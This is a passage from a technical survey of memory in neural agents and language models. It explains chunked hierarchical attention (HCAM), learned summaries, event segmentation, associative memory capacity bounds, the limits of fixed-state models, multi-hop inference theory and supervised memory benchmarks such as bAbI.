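   R = softmax(Q(x) · S)

4. The layer selects the k chunks with the highest relevance R.
5. Within each selected chunk Bᵢ, it performs ordinary transformer attention over the individual steps, written MHA(x, Bᵢ). MHA stands for multi-head attention, which is several key-value reads side by side, each with its own learned matrices.
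6. It weights the results by relevance, sums them and adds the total to x:

   y = x + Σᵢ Rᵢ · MHA(x, Bᵢ), where i runs over the k selected chunks

Suppose the memory in the box task holds four chunks, and the duck appears in the first. If the chunks' summary keys score 3, 1, 0 and 0 against the instruction to find the duck, their relevances are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. With k = 2, the layer opens the first two chunks. The detailed read of the first chunk can pick out the steps in which the duck rose from its box, and the layer weights the result by 0.81 in the sum. The two weights add up to 0.92, not 1, because the layer does not rescale them after discarding the other chunks.

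Each value in this memory is the whole sequence of steps in a chunk. With a single vector, the agent would have to compress the chunk before knowing which details it would need, and a chunk might show both the duck and the ball. Storing the sequence lets the agent pick out the relevant steps once it has the instruction. It also preserves the order of the moves, which the agent needs to tell a clockwise circle from an anticlockwise one. The summary key can be less detailed because it only has to get the right chunk into the top k.

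### The cost of a read

Full attention over N chunks of C steps makes NC comparisons for each query. HCAM compares the query with N summary keys and then with the C steps in each of the k chunks it selects, for a total of N + kC comparisons. With 64 chunks of 32 steps and k = 8, this comes to 64 + 8 × 32 = 320 comparisons instead of 2,048. Doubling the episode's length adds 64 comparisons for HCAM and 2,048 for full attention.

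Shorter chunks mean more summary keys to compare, while longer chunks mean more steps to search. For an episode of T steps split into chunks of C steps, with k chunks searched, the total number of comparisons, T/C + kC, is smallest when C = √(T/k). With T = 2,048 and k = 8, the best size is 16, which gives 128 + 128 = 256 comparisons. This calculation only counts comparisons, and a different size may suit the events better. Lampinen and colleagues used chunks of 32 steps for the ballet, 16 for the boxes and 4 for navigating city streets.

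Running time fell by less than these figures suggest. Agents with HCAM ran about 30 to 40 per cent faster than agents with a version of Transformer-XL, partly because they did without that version's extra gates. Attention over the past is only part of an agent's computation, which also includes processing images and choosing actions.

HCAM has to keep every step in memory because any chunk might turn out to be relevant, so it doesn't reduce storage. With four layers and 512 numbers per vector, each step adds 2,048 numbers, and a 10,000-step episode adds about 20 million. In 2021, Lampinen and colleagues considered tens of thousands of steps feasible.

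### Stopped gradients and the reconstruction loss

During training, HCAM blocks gradients from flowing back into the stored chunks, partly to save space. Passing a gradient back to an old observation would require keeping all the intermediate results from encoding it, whereas HCAM stores only the vectors. The other reason is that top-k selection, like a winner-takes-all read, gives no gradient for the entries it leaves out, so training could not improve the summary key of a relevant chunk that just misses the top k.

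The agent can still learn how to search and how to use what it finds, because it applies Q and the matrices inside the chunks when it reads. But as with Transformer-XL's cache, the agent cannot use a late mistake to correct its encoding of an earlier observation through the memory, even if it chose the wrong box because that observation's vectors never recorded the duck.

Lampinen and colleagues compensate with a reconstruction loss. At every step, the agent must reproduce the current image and any text it received, and the loss measures its errors. To keep those errors low, the agent's layers have to carry the details of the observation, so the vectors it saves are likely to contain the duck before the duck matters to the task. Without this loss, the agents failed at the ballet task and at learning new words.

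Reconstruction is an indirect solution because it rewards the agent for encoding the colour of the walls as well as the duck. The image loss is an average over all pixels, so an object that covers one per cent of the image contributes only about one per cent of the loss. A small object that is very important to the task could therefore be poorly encoded even when the loss is low.

### Averages and learned summaries

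Searching in two stages can give the best match much more weight, but only if the summary keys are good. Suppose one step among 2,048 scores 5 with the query and all the others score 0. In a flat softmax, that step gets 7 per cent of the weight. Now suppose the steps are split into 64 chunks of 32, and the summary key of the right chunk also scores 5 while the others score 0. That chunk gets 70 per cent of the relevance, and the step gets 83 per cent of the weight within it, or 58 per cent overall.

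If the summary key is an average, however, it scores only 5/32, or about 0.16, instead of 5, because the dot product with an average is the average of the dot products. The chunk then gets less than 2 per cent of the relevance, and the step ends up with 1.5 per cent overall, which is worse than in the flat search. The network can raise the score by learning a larger Q, but this also magnifies chance matches with the other 31 steps. Averaging therefore works much better for events that fill most of a chunk, such as a dance, than for a brief flash.

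The agent has some protection against this. A weak match can still rank in the top k, and the upper layers save vectors that already combine several recent steps, so traces of a brief event can spread to neighbouring steps. Even so, Lampinen and colleagues call averaging a relatively naive method and suggest learning the summaries instead.

*Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to do this. After every 256 steps, its transformer produces 32 summary vectors. It then attends to these and all earlier summaries, but no longer to the steps. In a simulated house where the agent had to find one object after another, it had a 7.5 per cent higher success rate than a transformer that attended to everything, and it needed an eighth as many vectors.

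Unlike HCAM, Memo lets gradients flow through all the summaries in a 4,096-step training run, so a late reward can change what the agent records early on. To test whether this matters, Gupta and colleagues took an agent trained on shorter sequences and continued its training with gradients reaching either all the preceding segments or only the last two. The agent benefited less from its earlier exploration when gradients reached only two segments. After about 16,000 steps, four times the length of a training run, the two versions performed alike.

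The agent did best with 32 summary vectors per segment and worst with 64, possibly because the longer summaries stored redundant information and fitted the training length too closely. Varying the segment length between 205 and 307 steps during training worked much better than fixing it at 256.

Memo has no second stage, so if a summary leaves out the duck, the agent cannot go back to the original steps. An agent with HCAM can, if it selects the right chunk. Memo therefore saves storage as well as computation, but it depends more on predicting what will matter later.

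### Where one chunk should end and the next begin

With fixed chunks of 32 steps, a 16-step dance crosses a chunk boundary from 15 of its 32 possible starting positions within a chunk. The agent then has to select two chunks to recover the whole dance, and each chunk's summary key describes only part of it. Splitting dances did little harm in the ballet task, where HCAM performed well with several chunk sizes. For street navigation, Lampinen and colleagues overlapped neighbouring chunks by one step, so that every move from one place to the next falls within a single chunk.

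*Spatially-Aware Transformer for Embodied Agents* (Cho, Yoon and Ahn, 2024) groups steps by place instead. If an agent is in the kitchen at steps 1, 3 and 5 and in the hall at steps 2 and 4, the kitchen steps form one chunk and the hall steps another. Each chunk's summary key is the average of the chunk's vectors plus a vector for the place, and the rest of the search follows HCAM. Unlike in HCAM, gradients flow through the memory.

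Cho and colleagues tested this in a grid of rooms, each with its own dancer. The agent could change rooms at every step, so it saw each dance in fragments. After 1,280 steps, it had to name a particular dancer's dance. Chunking by place gave better accuracy than chunking by time, and the gap widened as the number of rooms grew from 9 to 25. Both versions received the same location labels, so the labels alone cannot explain the difference. Reading took about 7.5 milliseconds with either kind of chunk and 8.4 without chunks.

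The test favours this design because every question concerns something that happened in one room. The design also needs location labels, but rough ones may be enough, because approximate locations worked well in a related image-generation task. Chunking by place would scatter an event that moves through several rooms, just as chunking by time scatters the events in this test.

Organizing memory by place also helps when the memory is too small to hold everything. If an agent always discards its oldest steps, it will lose those from the kitchen once it has stayed in the hall for long enough. Cho and colleagues give each place its own share of the memory. In another version, the agent learns which of several rules for discarding steps suits the task. In one test, the agent saw a coloured box, spent 80 steps in a second room with space for only 40 steps in memory, and then had to choose a box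 of the same colour. It learned to discard steps from the room where it had spent the most time, which kept the box in memory.

Boundaries can also depend on what the agent observes. *Graceful forgetting* (2025), a work on memory as a process, distinguishes online methods, which use only the observations before a boundary, from offline methods, which use the observations on both sides. One offline method it describes starts with a boundary after every observation and removes those between similar stretches. An agent that acts as it observes has to place its boundaries online, at least at first.

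One online signal is surprise, which *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) uses to decide which moments a robot should store. A video model turns the latest frames into a vector z, and the robot keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number in z over the last 64 steps. Surprise is the average of |z − μ| / σ over all the numbers in z. When surprise peaks above a threshold, the robot stores eight frames from around that moment.

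Storing only surprising moments kept 1.7 per cent of the frames. A language model then used these frames, together with a map of the robot's surroundings, to answer questions about what the robot had seen. Its accuracy was 0.796, compared with 0.761 when the robot stored the same number of moments at regular intervals or at random, and 0.711 with the map alone. For questions about when something happened, storage by surprise produced smaller errors than the map alone, while regular and random storage produced larger ones. The method needs no training on the task, but it assumes that people will ask about surprising moments. If someone quietly puts down a key that the robot will need an hour later, the robot may not store that moment.

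Other robot memories use similar signals. *KEMO* (2026) selects frames at peaks in the robot's motion and drops those that show no meaningful change in the scene, while *EventVLA* (2026) always keeps the first frame and adds frames from later events. *Visual Agentic Memory* (2026) is closer to HCAM's two stages. It splits video into events at points where consecutive moments differ strongly, has a model summarize each event, and searches the summaries first, then the frames. Fixed chunks also cause problems in text, so *All-in-One Memory* (2026) divides an agent's history where the topic changes.

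### More than two levels

In very long episodes, searching even the summary keys takes a lot of computation. Lampinen and colleagues suggest grouping chunks into larger chunks, and those into still larger ones, so that the computation per search grows only with the logarithm of the episode's length. *Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a store of this kind for language-model agents, with several layers searched from the top down.

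In *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory*, Andrychowicz and Kurach (2016) had already arranged memory as a deep binary tree with the items at the bottom. A small learned network combines each pair of vectors into a summary on the level above. A search starts at the top and goes left or right at each level, so it reaches any of a million items in 20 decisions. After a write, the network updates only the summaries above the changed item.

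Andrychowicz and Kurach trained the system on trees with up to 32 items, then tested it on inputs two to four times longer. When it merged two sorted lists, 2.5 per cent of its answers contained a mistake, whereas an LSTM with ordinary attention made a mistake in every answer. A choice between left and right has no gradient, so they had to train the search by trial and error. They tried a soft version that follows every branch at once. This was slightly easier to train, but it visits every item and generalized less well to larger memories.

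A deeper search also has more chances to go wrong. If each of 20 decisions is right 99 per cent of the time, the search finds the correct item only 82 per cent of the time. Following several branches at each level, as HCAM does with its top k chunks, requires more comparisons, but the search can still succeed when the correct branch is not ranked first.

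## Theory: how much a memory can hold and how many steps of inference it allows

Most of the memories described so far give each entry its own slot, so their storage grows with the number of entries. Kohonen's 1972 correlation matrix memory instead stores all its key-value pairs in one matrix of fixed size. The pairs then interfere with one another, and the interference is simple enough to calculate.

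### Interference between keys

The memory stores a pair by multiplying every number in the key by every number in the value. This gives a table called an outer product, and the memory adds up the tables for all its pairs. Gershman and colleagues write keys and values as rows of numbers, so the matrix M and the result v̂ of reading it with a query q are

M = Σₙ kₙᵀ vₙ

v̂ = qM = Σₙ (q · kₙ) vₙ

If the query is a stored key kᵢ of length 1, the result is the wanted value plus interference:

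v̂ = vᵢ + Σₙ≠ᵢ (kᵢ · kₙ) vₙ

The result also includes every other stored value, scaled by the overlap between its key and the query. Suppose the duck has the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 0) for the left box, while the ball has the key (0.5, 0.87) and the value (0, 1) for the middle box. Both keys have length 1, and their overlap is 0.5. The matrix has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.87). Reading it with the duck's key returns (1, 0.5), which is the left box plus half of the middle box. The left box still has the higher score, but if the keys of ten objects in the middle box each overlapped with the duck's key by 0.2, together they would add 2 to the middle box's score, and the read would point to the wrong box.

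Keys at right angles to one another do not interfere, but at most d keys of d numbers can all be at right angles. Random keys overlap a little, and *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) estimates that with N stored pairs, the ratio of noise to signal is about N/d. With keys of 64 numbers, the noise is as strong as the signal at about 64 pairs.

A softmax read suppresses most of this interference. With a key strength β of 10, the duck's score of 1 and the ball's score of 0.5 become weights of 0.993 and 0.007. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) finds that capacity grows exponentially with β if the gap between the scores stays the same, though it is finite for any fixed β. However, the softmax needs a separate score for every key, so the network has to keep all the keys rather than add them together as the matrix does.

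If a transformer leaves out the softmax, its attention becomes a matrix memory of this kind, as Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show. They also improve the way it writes. Their delta rule first reads the value that the memory currently returns for a key, then writes only the difference from the new value, scaled by a learned rate η:

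M ← M + η kᵀ(v − kM)

If the duck moves from the left box to the middle one, a memory updated by simple addition returns both boxes with equal weight. With the delta rule and η = 1, it returns only the middle box. But the delta rule doesn't remove interference between different keys. If the memory stores the duck and then the ball, it returns the ball's box exactly but gives (0.75, 0.5) for the duck.

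### Capacity of Hopfield networks

The best-known capacity results concern Hopfield networks, in which each stored pattern is both key and value. In the classical version, a pattern is a list of D numbers, each 1 or −1. The network starts from a damaged pattern and flips one number at a time until it reaches a stable state.

Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, derive the capacity by starting the network at a stored pattern and asking whether it stays there. The pattern itself pushes each number towards its correct sign, and the other K − 1 patterns add random noise. If the noise has less than a 1 per cent chance of flipping a given number, then

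K < Dⁿ⁻¹ / (6.6 × (2n − 3)!!)

Here n is the power to which the network raises the match between its state and each pattern, and the double factorial is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. The classical network has n = 2. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner studied similar networks with higher powers in 1987, and Krotov and Hopfield applied the idea to pattern recognition in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016). Replacing the power with an exponential function raises the capacity further.

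| Network | Capacity for random patterns | Rough figure for D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, every pattern free of errors | D / (4 log D) | 5 |
| Classical, a few errors allowed | 0.14 D | 14 |
| Third power | Proportional to D² | 500 |
| Exponential | Proportional to 2^(D/2) | 10¹⁵ |

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to patterns of ordinary decimal numbers. Its update turns out to be a softmax read, with the stored patterns X as both keys and values:

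q ← X softmax(β Xᵀq)

For random patterns of equal length, the network can provably store at least √p · c^((d−1)/4) patterns with probability 1 − p, where d is the number of dimensions and c depends mainly on β and the patterns' length. This bound grows exponentially with d, but it can be small when d is small. In one worked example, with 20 dimensions and p = 0.001, it guarantees only about 7 patterns. With 64 dimensions and the other settings unchanged, it guarantees more than 1.6 million.

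With β = 1, capacity grows exponentially with the dimension d, but a transformer divides its scores by √d. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (Lucibello and Mézard, 2023) shows that this division makes capacity grow exponentially with √d instead. Taken at face value, the paper's formula gives a capacity of about e⁸, or 3,000 patterns, for 64 dimensions and a scaling constant of 1. A trained network can recover some of the lost capacity by learning keys and queries with larger norms.

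Lucibello and Mézard also distinguish retrieving a typical pattern from retrieving every pattern. For patterns drawn from a normal distribution, a randomly chosen one is almost certainly retrievable when the memory holds up to about e^(0.5d) patterns, but they guarantee retrieval of every pattern only up to about e^(0.17d). A memory can therefore do well on average and still lose a particular entry that the agent needs.

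A query is usually an incomplete version of the stored pattern it should retrieve, so it also matters how far the query can be from that pattern and still retrieve it. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) reports that the exponential network tolerates almost as much damage to the query as the classical one, while Ramsauer and colleagues note that this tolerance vanishes at 2^(d/2) patterns. The two results probably apply to different numbers of stored patterns. Lucibello and Mézard find that the tolerance is very large when the memory is far below capacity and shrinks as it fills.

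All these results assume random patterns, but an agent's observations are far from random. Ramsauer and colleagues bound the error in retrieving a stored pattern by a quantity proportional to N e^(−βΔ), where N is the number of patterns and Δ is the gap between the pattern's score with itself and its highest score with any other pattern. Raising βΔ by only 6.9 offsets a thousandfold increase in N. But two nearly identical camera frames have a gap close to zero, and the read then converges to an average of similar frames. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) replaces the softmax with functions that can assign weights of exactly zero, which allows exact retrieval of well-separated patterns while keeping the exponential capacity.

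The exponential results count how many patterns a read can tell apart. The network still has to store each pattern and compare it with the query, so the results also don't show that a small memory can hold a huge number of facts. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) treats the comparison separately and examines how large keys and queries must be to select the right entries in every context.

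### Fixed states and growing memories

A recurrent network's state does not grow with its input. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a limit on all models with this property, using the task of copying a string. Once such a model has read the string, it has only its state to work from, so two strings that lead to the same state must produce the same output. A model with S possible states can therefore copy at most S strings. With an alphabet of D letters there are D^L strings of length L, which gives

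error ≥ 1 − S / D^L

For example, an 8-bit state has 256 possible values, but there are 17,576 strings of three letters, so the model can copy at most 1.5 per cent of them. To copy most strings, the state needs a number of bits proportional to their length. Better training cannot remove this limit, because the proof depends only on the number of possible states. The limit still allows success when there is little to remember, as in the box task, where three objects in three boxes have only six arrangements.

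A transformer keeps a key and a value for every position, so its memory grows with the length of the string. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies a string by lookup. The first layer gives each position a key that encodes the last n letters. To produce the next letter, the second layer finds where the last n letters of the copy occur in the original string and returns the letter that follows them. This fails only if the original contains the same n letters twice. For a random string of L letters from an alphabet of D letters, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ, which is 0.8 per cent when L = 300, D = 26 and n = 5.

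To find out what networks learn in practice, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers, an LSTM and Mamba, a more recent model with a fixed-size state, to copy strings of letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM did not learn the task. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, the fixed-state models failed almost as soon as the strings got longer, while a transformer with the position encoding used in the proof copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly. This transformer seems to have learned a similar lookup, because its accuracy began to fall when the researchers planted repeated sequences of five or more letters.

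The counting argument explains only part of this gap. According to Jelassi and colleagues, a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A state that size could hold a string of a few hundred letters, but the model may not learn to store it during training.

The order of the information also matters. In another test, the model received a string and a short sequence from it, and had to return what followed that sequence. The fixed-state models generalized perfectly to strings longer than those in training when the sequence came first, because they could search for it while reading the string and discard the rest. They did poorly on longer strings when the sequence came last. The box task has this harder order, since the instruction comes after the objects have disappeared.

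Jelassi and colleagues found the same weakness in models trained on ordinary text. When a list of names and phone numbers had at least 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters looked up numbers more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. But fixed-state models use a constant amount of computation per step, and Jelassi and colleagues cite work in which LSTMs tracked a small changing variable over long sequences better than transformers did. They recommend combining the two kinds of model. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) does this by joining a growing key-value memory to a matrix memory of constant size.

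### Many hops in a few layers

Some questions need several facts, each of which shows where to find the next. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study this with the k-hop task. Take the string b a e b c a b e b d e a. For one hop, the model starts from the last letter, a, finds the previous a, and returns the letter after it, which is b. For two hops, it continues from that b, finds the previous b, and returns the letter after it, which is c. If Xᵢ is the letter at position i, then

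find¹(i) = the largest j ≤ i for which Xⱼ₋₁ = Xᵢ

findᵏ(i) = find¹(findᵏ⁻¹(i))

and the answer for position i is the letter at position findᵏ(i).

Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer can follow k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. That is 6 layers for 16 hops and 11 for 1,000, even though the task seems to require k reads in a row because each hop starts where the last one ended. One attention head per layer is enough, and the vectors don't have to get wider as k grows.

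The saving is possible because every position can search at the same time. Suppose a story says that the garage is in the street, the car is in the garage, the bag is in the car and the coin is in the bag. After one round of lookups, each entry points to the place its own sentence mentions, so the coin points to the bag and the bag to the car. In the second round, each entry copies the pointer of the entry it points to. The coin now points to the car, and the car points to the street. In the third round, the coin copies the car's pointer and reaches the street, four hops away. The distance doubles with every round, so five rounds cover 16 hops. The letter task uses one more layer, in which each letter records the one before it, for a total of six layers.

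The end-to-end memory network computes each stored vector from a single sentence, and only the query changes between reads, so each read can follow at most one link in a chain of inference.

Sanford and colleagues also give evidence that transformers cannot do much better. They show that computers with limited memory, exchanging messages in rounds, can simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds. According to a widely used conjecture, such computers need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2. If the conjecture is true, a transformer needs a depth proportional to log k. This lower bound applies when k grows as a power of the string's length, up to its square root, and the width times the number of heads grows more slowly than k. A wider transformer could need less depth, and the conjecture is unproven.

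It has been proved, without relying on a conjecture, that a recurrent network needs either k layers or a width of at least the order of N/k⁶ on a string of length N. Sanford and colleagues prove similar limits for several forms of attention that need less computation, including one that combines a sliding window with regularly spaced positions that all others can attend to. HCAM chooses its chunks by their content, so this result does not show whether it has the same limit. A one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate steps needs at least k of them, unless it is very wide.

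Training came close to the theoretical limit in a small test. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet, with up to 16 hops. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five layers up to 8 and six layers up to 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns resembled the intermediate pointers in the proof. However, the training data gave the correct answer at every position, which an agent learning from reward would not have. The theorem also assumes that each layer can compute any function of a single position's vector, and Sanford and colleagues leave open why training finds these solutions.

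### A theory of hierarchical memory

Both the copying lookup and the pointer method let each position attend to all earlier ones, which is the cost that hierarchical search tries to avoid. The theory of hierarchical search is much less developed. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents*, describe it with three operators:

- Extraction turns raw data into small units, such as sentences or events.
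- Coarsening divides the units into groups and gives each group a representative, such as a summary or a label. Repeating it adds further levels.
- Traversal takes a query and a limit on length, and selects the units to retrieve.

Talebirad and colleagues fit eleven systems built around language models into this scheme. HCAM also fits. It extracts one vector per step, coarsens by averaging the vectors in each 32-step chunk, and traverses by choosing the best k chunks before searching inside them.

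The central quantity is self-sufficiency, the share of a group's information that its representative preserves:

SS = I(G; ρ(G)) / H(G)

H(G) is the number of bits needed to describe the group G, and I(G; ρ(G)) is the number of bits that the representative ρ(G) reveals about it. The ratio I(G; ρ(G))/H(G) is near 1 for a detailed summary and near 0 for a label such as "travel". Talebirad and colleagues argue that this ratio should determine how a system searches its memory. If the summaries are detailed, the system can search all levels at once and answer from whatever it finds. If they are labels, it should work down from the top, because a label only indicates where to look. By this reasoning, Memo needs self-sufficient summaries, while labels are enough for HCAM.

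Even a label has to carry enough information to distinguish its group from the others. If there are n equally likely groups and the representatives provide I bits about which one is right, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error for a system that picks one group:

error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ n

With 4 bits, the error rate is at least 17 per cent for 64 groups and 50 per cent for 1,024. Selecting several groups, as HCAM does, relaxes this limit. Talebirad and colleagues also calculate that a search from the top makes the fewest comparisons when each node has e ≈ 2.7 branches, or three in practice. This favours deep trees, but the risk of taking a wrong branch accumulates with each level.

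The theory is more useful for organizing designs than for predicting results. Talebirad and colleagues say that no controlled test has yet compared matched and mismatched pairs of summary and search. Shannon information cannot be computed directly for natural language, so they propose estimating self-sufficiency with a language model, but they have not yet tested whether the estimate predicts good retrieval. Their proof that each level loses information assumes a fixed hierarchy built without knowledge of the query, whereas many agents reorganize their memories as they go.

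A search from the top also assumes that a group whose summary looks irrelevant has no relevant members. This can fail when the summary is an average over 32 steps and the duck appears in only one of them. Talebirad and colleagues give no bound on how often this happens.

### Keys and values in the brain

Gershman and colleagues argue that brains separate keys from values too. In their account, the hippocampus stores keys that are easy to tell apart, and the neocortex stores the content. The theory predicts that forgetting is mostly a failure to find memories that still exist.

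Several findings fit this. In one experiment, people learned a series of word lists and then had to recall the list before the latest one. Their performance depended on the length of the list they were recalling, not the latest one. This suggests that new words had not pushed out old ones. In another experiment, rats learned to expect a shock in one place, but a week later they also froze in other places. Briefly returning them to the original place restored the distinction, except in rats with damage to the hippocampus. Evidence also suggests that the hippocampus reduces interference between similar memories. As people learn overlapping routes, their hippocampal activity for the shared locations comes to differ more between routes, and the people with the largest changes distinguish the routes best.

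People can often tell that they know an answer before they can recall it. This is easier to explain with a key-value memory than with one that compares the query with the content itself, because the query can match a key without retrieving the value.

Gershman and colleagues also ran two simulations. In the first, they trained a small set of keys and values by gradient descent to return the right class for each key. The keys of different classes moved apart, while the values came to represent the classes' features, so training can produce this difference in roles, at least in a toy problem. In the second, a network learned to recognize handwritten digits and then items of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 99 to 9 per cent. Because a trained linear layer is equivalent to its initial weights plus a key-value memory of its training, the researchers could amplify the entries from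 the digit training, and the network could then recognize digits again without retraining. However, they knew which entries to amplify, and a brain or an agent would have to work that out from a cue.

Gershman and colleagues call the links between key-value memory and the brain "speculative". Keys and values might contain the same information, which makes it hard to show that people cannot recall the contents of a key. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, another model they review, reproduces the activity of hippocampal cells that respond to particular places, although its hippocampus uses the same representations for both keys and values. One prediction that could help is that the changes that push similar memories apart should be reversible, but nobody had tested this when Gershman and colleagues wrote in 2025.

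## Supervised tests of multi-step inference

Allowing several hops is only useful if the network learns to use them during training. Supervised tests are the simplest way to check this, because the network gets feedback on every question and, unlike an agent in the box task, doesn't have to explore or move. If it still fails, the likely causes are its memory, the way it reads that memory, or the training method.

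However, the correct answer doesn't show which stored facts lead to it. A network trained to answer "kitchen" to "where is the coin?" still has to learn to look up the bag along the way. Much of the debate about these tests is over whether networks trained only on answers learn such searches or reach the answers without them.

The results in this section date from 2015 to 2021. They come mostly from small networks trained separately for each test, so they are evidence about memory designs, not about what current models can do.

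### The bAbI stories

Jason Weston and other researchers introduced the bAbI questions in 2015. A program generates short stories from templates, using fewer than 200 different words. In one story, Sam walks into the kitchen, picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops the apple. To locate the apple, a network has to combine the story's last two sentences and ignore the kitchen.

There are 20 types of question. Some need one, two or three supporting sentences, while others involve counting, deduction or finding a path between places. The larger version has 10,000 training questions of each type, and the smaller one has 1,000. Researchers usually count a type as solved if the network answers at least 95 per cent of its test questions correctly.

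Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained their end-to-end memory network on all 20 types together and varied the number of hops. With the larger training set, it gave these percentages of wrong answers:

| Question type | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Two supporting facts | 62.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Three supporting facts | 80.0 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
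| Basic deduction | 42.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Basic induction | 47.3 | 46.4 | 0.4 |
| Path finding | 91.0 | 80.8 | 73.3 |
| Mean of all 20 types | 24.5 | 10.9 | 7.9 |

As expected, the second hop removed almost all the errors on questions that need two facts and made no difference to those that need one. The third hop's effect is harder to interpret, because it barely helped on questions that need three facts but nearly eliminated the errors on induction. In an induction question, the network is told, for example, that Brian and Julius are lions and that Julius is white, and has to conclude that Brian is white. A third hop was not enough by itself, since a different three-hop network, which used the same weights for every hop, still got 49.2 per cent of the induction questions wrong.

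Sukhbaatar and colleagues also compared their end-to-end network with a winner-takes-all memory network whose training data marked the supporting sentences. With 10,000 examples per type, the network trained on marked sentences got 3.2 per cent of the questions wrong, and the best end-to-end network got 4.2 per cent wrong. Marking the sentences helped more with only 1,000 examples per type, when the error rates were 6.7 per cent and about 12 per cent respectively.

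The winner-takes-all network did badly without the marked sentences. In their place, the researchers gave it a rule of thumb that each read must share a word with the question or the previous read. Even with the larger training set, the network got 39.2 per cent of the questions wrong, slightly more than an LSTM's 36.4 per cent. Soft reading seems to have made up for much of the missing supervision.

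The differentiable neural computer had a harder version of the test. It received each story one word at a time, so, unlike the end-to-end network, it also had to learn what to write to its memory. Graves and colleagues reported that a single network trained on all 20 types got 3.8 per cent of the questions wrong and failed on two types. The best earlier network trained on all the types together got 7.5 per cent wrong and failed on six. However, the 3.8 per cent figure was for the best network, and Rae and colleagues reported a mean error more than three times as high for the same design.

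### Underground routes and family trees

Many bAbI stories describe a graph, a set of points joined by labelled links. For example, "John is in the playground" links John to the playground. Graves and colleagues therefore also tested the differentiable neural computer on graphs directly, giving it the links in random order and then a question.

The network was trained on random graphs labelled with numbers, starting with small graphs and easy questions and moving on to larger graphs and harder questions. The labels changed from graph to graph, so the network could not store any particular map in its weights. It was then tested, without further training, on the central interchange stations of the London Underground and on an invented family tree.

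| Task | Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traversal | Where does a journey lead, given the starting station and the line for each of seven steps? | 98.8% |
| Shortest path | What is the shortest route between two stations four steps apart? | 55.3% |
| Inference | Who is a person's relative, such as a maternal great uncle, four links away? | 81.8% |

In the traversal task, the question specifies the line for every step, which determines what the network has to look up next. In the shortest-path task, the network has to choose among the lines at each station. This was much harder to learn than following a given route. The network scored much lower, even though the program ruled out moves along links that did not exist and, during training, sometimes replaced the network's choice with the best move.

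In the inference task, the network saw only links between close relatives, such as parents and children. Each of 400 labels, such as "maternal great uncle", stood for a fixed sequence of two to five links. The network was never shown these sequences and had to infer them from the correct answers during training. Because the relations were defined the same way in every graph, the network could store the definitions in its weights, while its memory stored the links in each family. The test therefore shows that the network could apply familiar relations to new people, but not that it could learn a new relation from a description.

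Graves and colleagues searched extensively for good settings, but their best LSTM never completed the first lesson of traversal, the easiest of the three tasks. It averaged 37 per cent accuracy after almost two million examples, while the differentiable neural computer reached 98.8 per cent on the final lesson after about one million. This is strong evidence that a separate memory works better than a recurrent state alone, but it doesn't show which part of the memory made the difference.

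### Paired associative inference

Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2020), in *MEMO*, worried that bAbI's training and test stories have so much in common that networks can exploit the repetition instead of reasoning. They borrowed a neuroscience test called paired associative inference. For example, someone who sees a girl with a woman, and a few weeks later sees the same girl with a man, can infer that the woman and the man are connected without ever having seen them together.

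In the test, the woman is image A, the girl is B and the man is C. The memory holds the pairs A–B and B–C in separate slots, along with the pairs from 15 other sequences. A question shows the network a cue, A, and two candidates. The network has to choose C over C′, the last image of a different sequence. Both candidates come from the same position in their sequences and both are in memory, so the network can tell them apart only by using B, which links A to C. Half the questions are direct, such as A–B, and the network can answer them from a single slot.

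Longer sequences require the network to combine more pairs. Connecting A with E in the sequence A–B–C–D–E takes four. The training and test photographs came from separate sets and were paired at random, so the network could not learn the associations in advance.

Their network, MEMO (unrelated to the later agent memory Memo), modifies the end-to-end memory network in two ways. The earlier network adds up the vectors of the items in a slot, using fixed weights to mark their positions. MEMO concatenates the vectors before a learned matrix turns them into a key or a value. For example, the plain sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (1, 1), while concatenating them gives (1, 0, 0, 1). Concatenation keeps the items separate, so training can find a key that emphasizes one image and a value that returns the other. MEMO can also use multi-head attention, as a transformer does.

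The second change lets the network choose how many hops to make. After each hop, a small recurrent network decides whether to stop, based on the number of hops so far and how much the attention weights have changed since the previous hop. If the weights have stopped changing, another read will probably return the same information. The researchers trained this small network by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct answer and a penalty for extra hops. They trained the rest of MEMO by supervised learning.

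Banino and colleagues compared MEMO with the two earlier memory networks and with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same transformer layer repeatedly. These are the percentages of correct answers for the two most distant images in each sequence:

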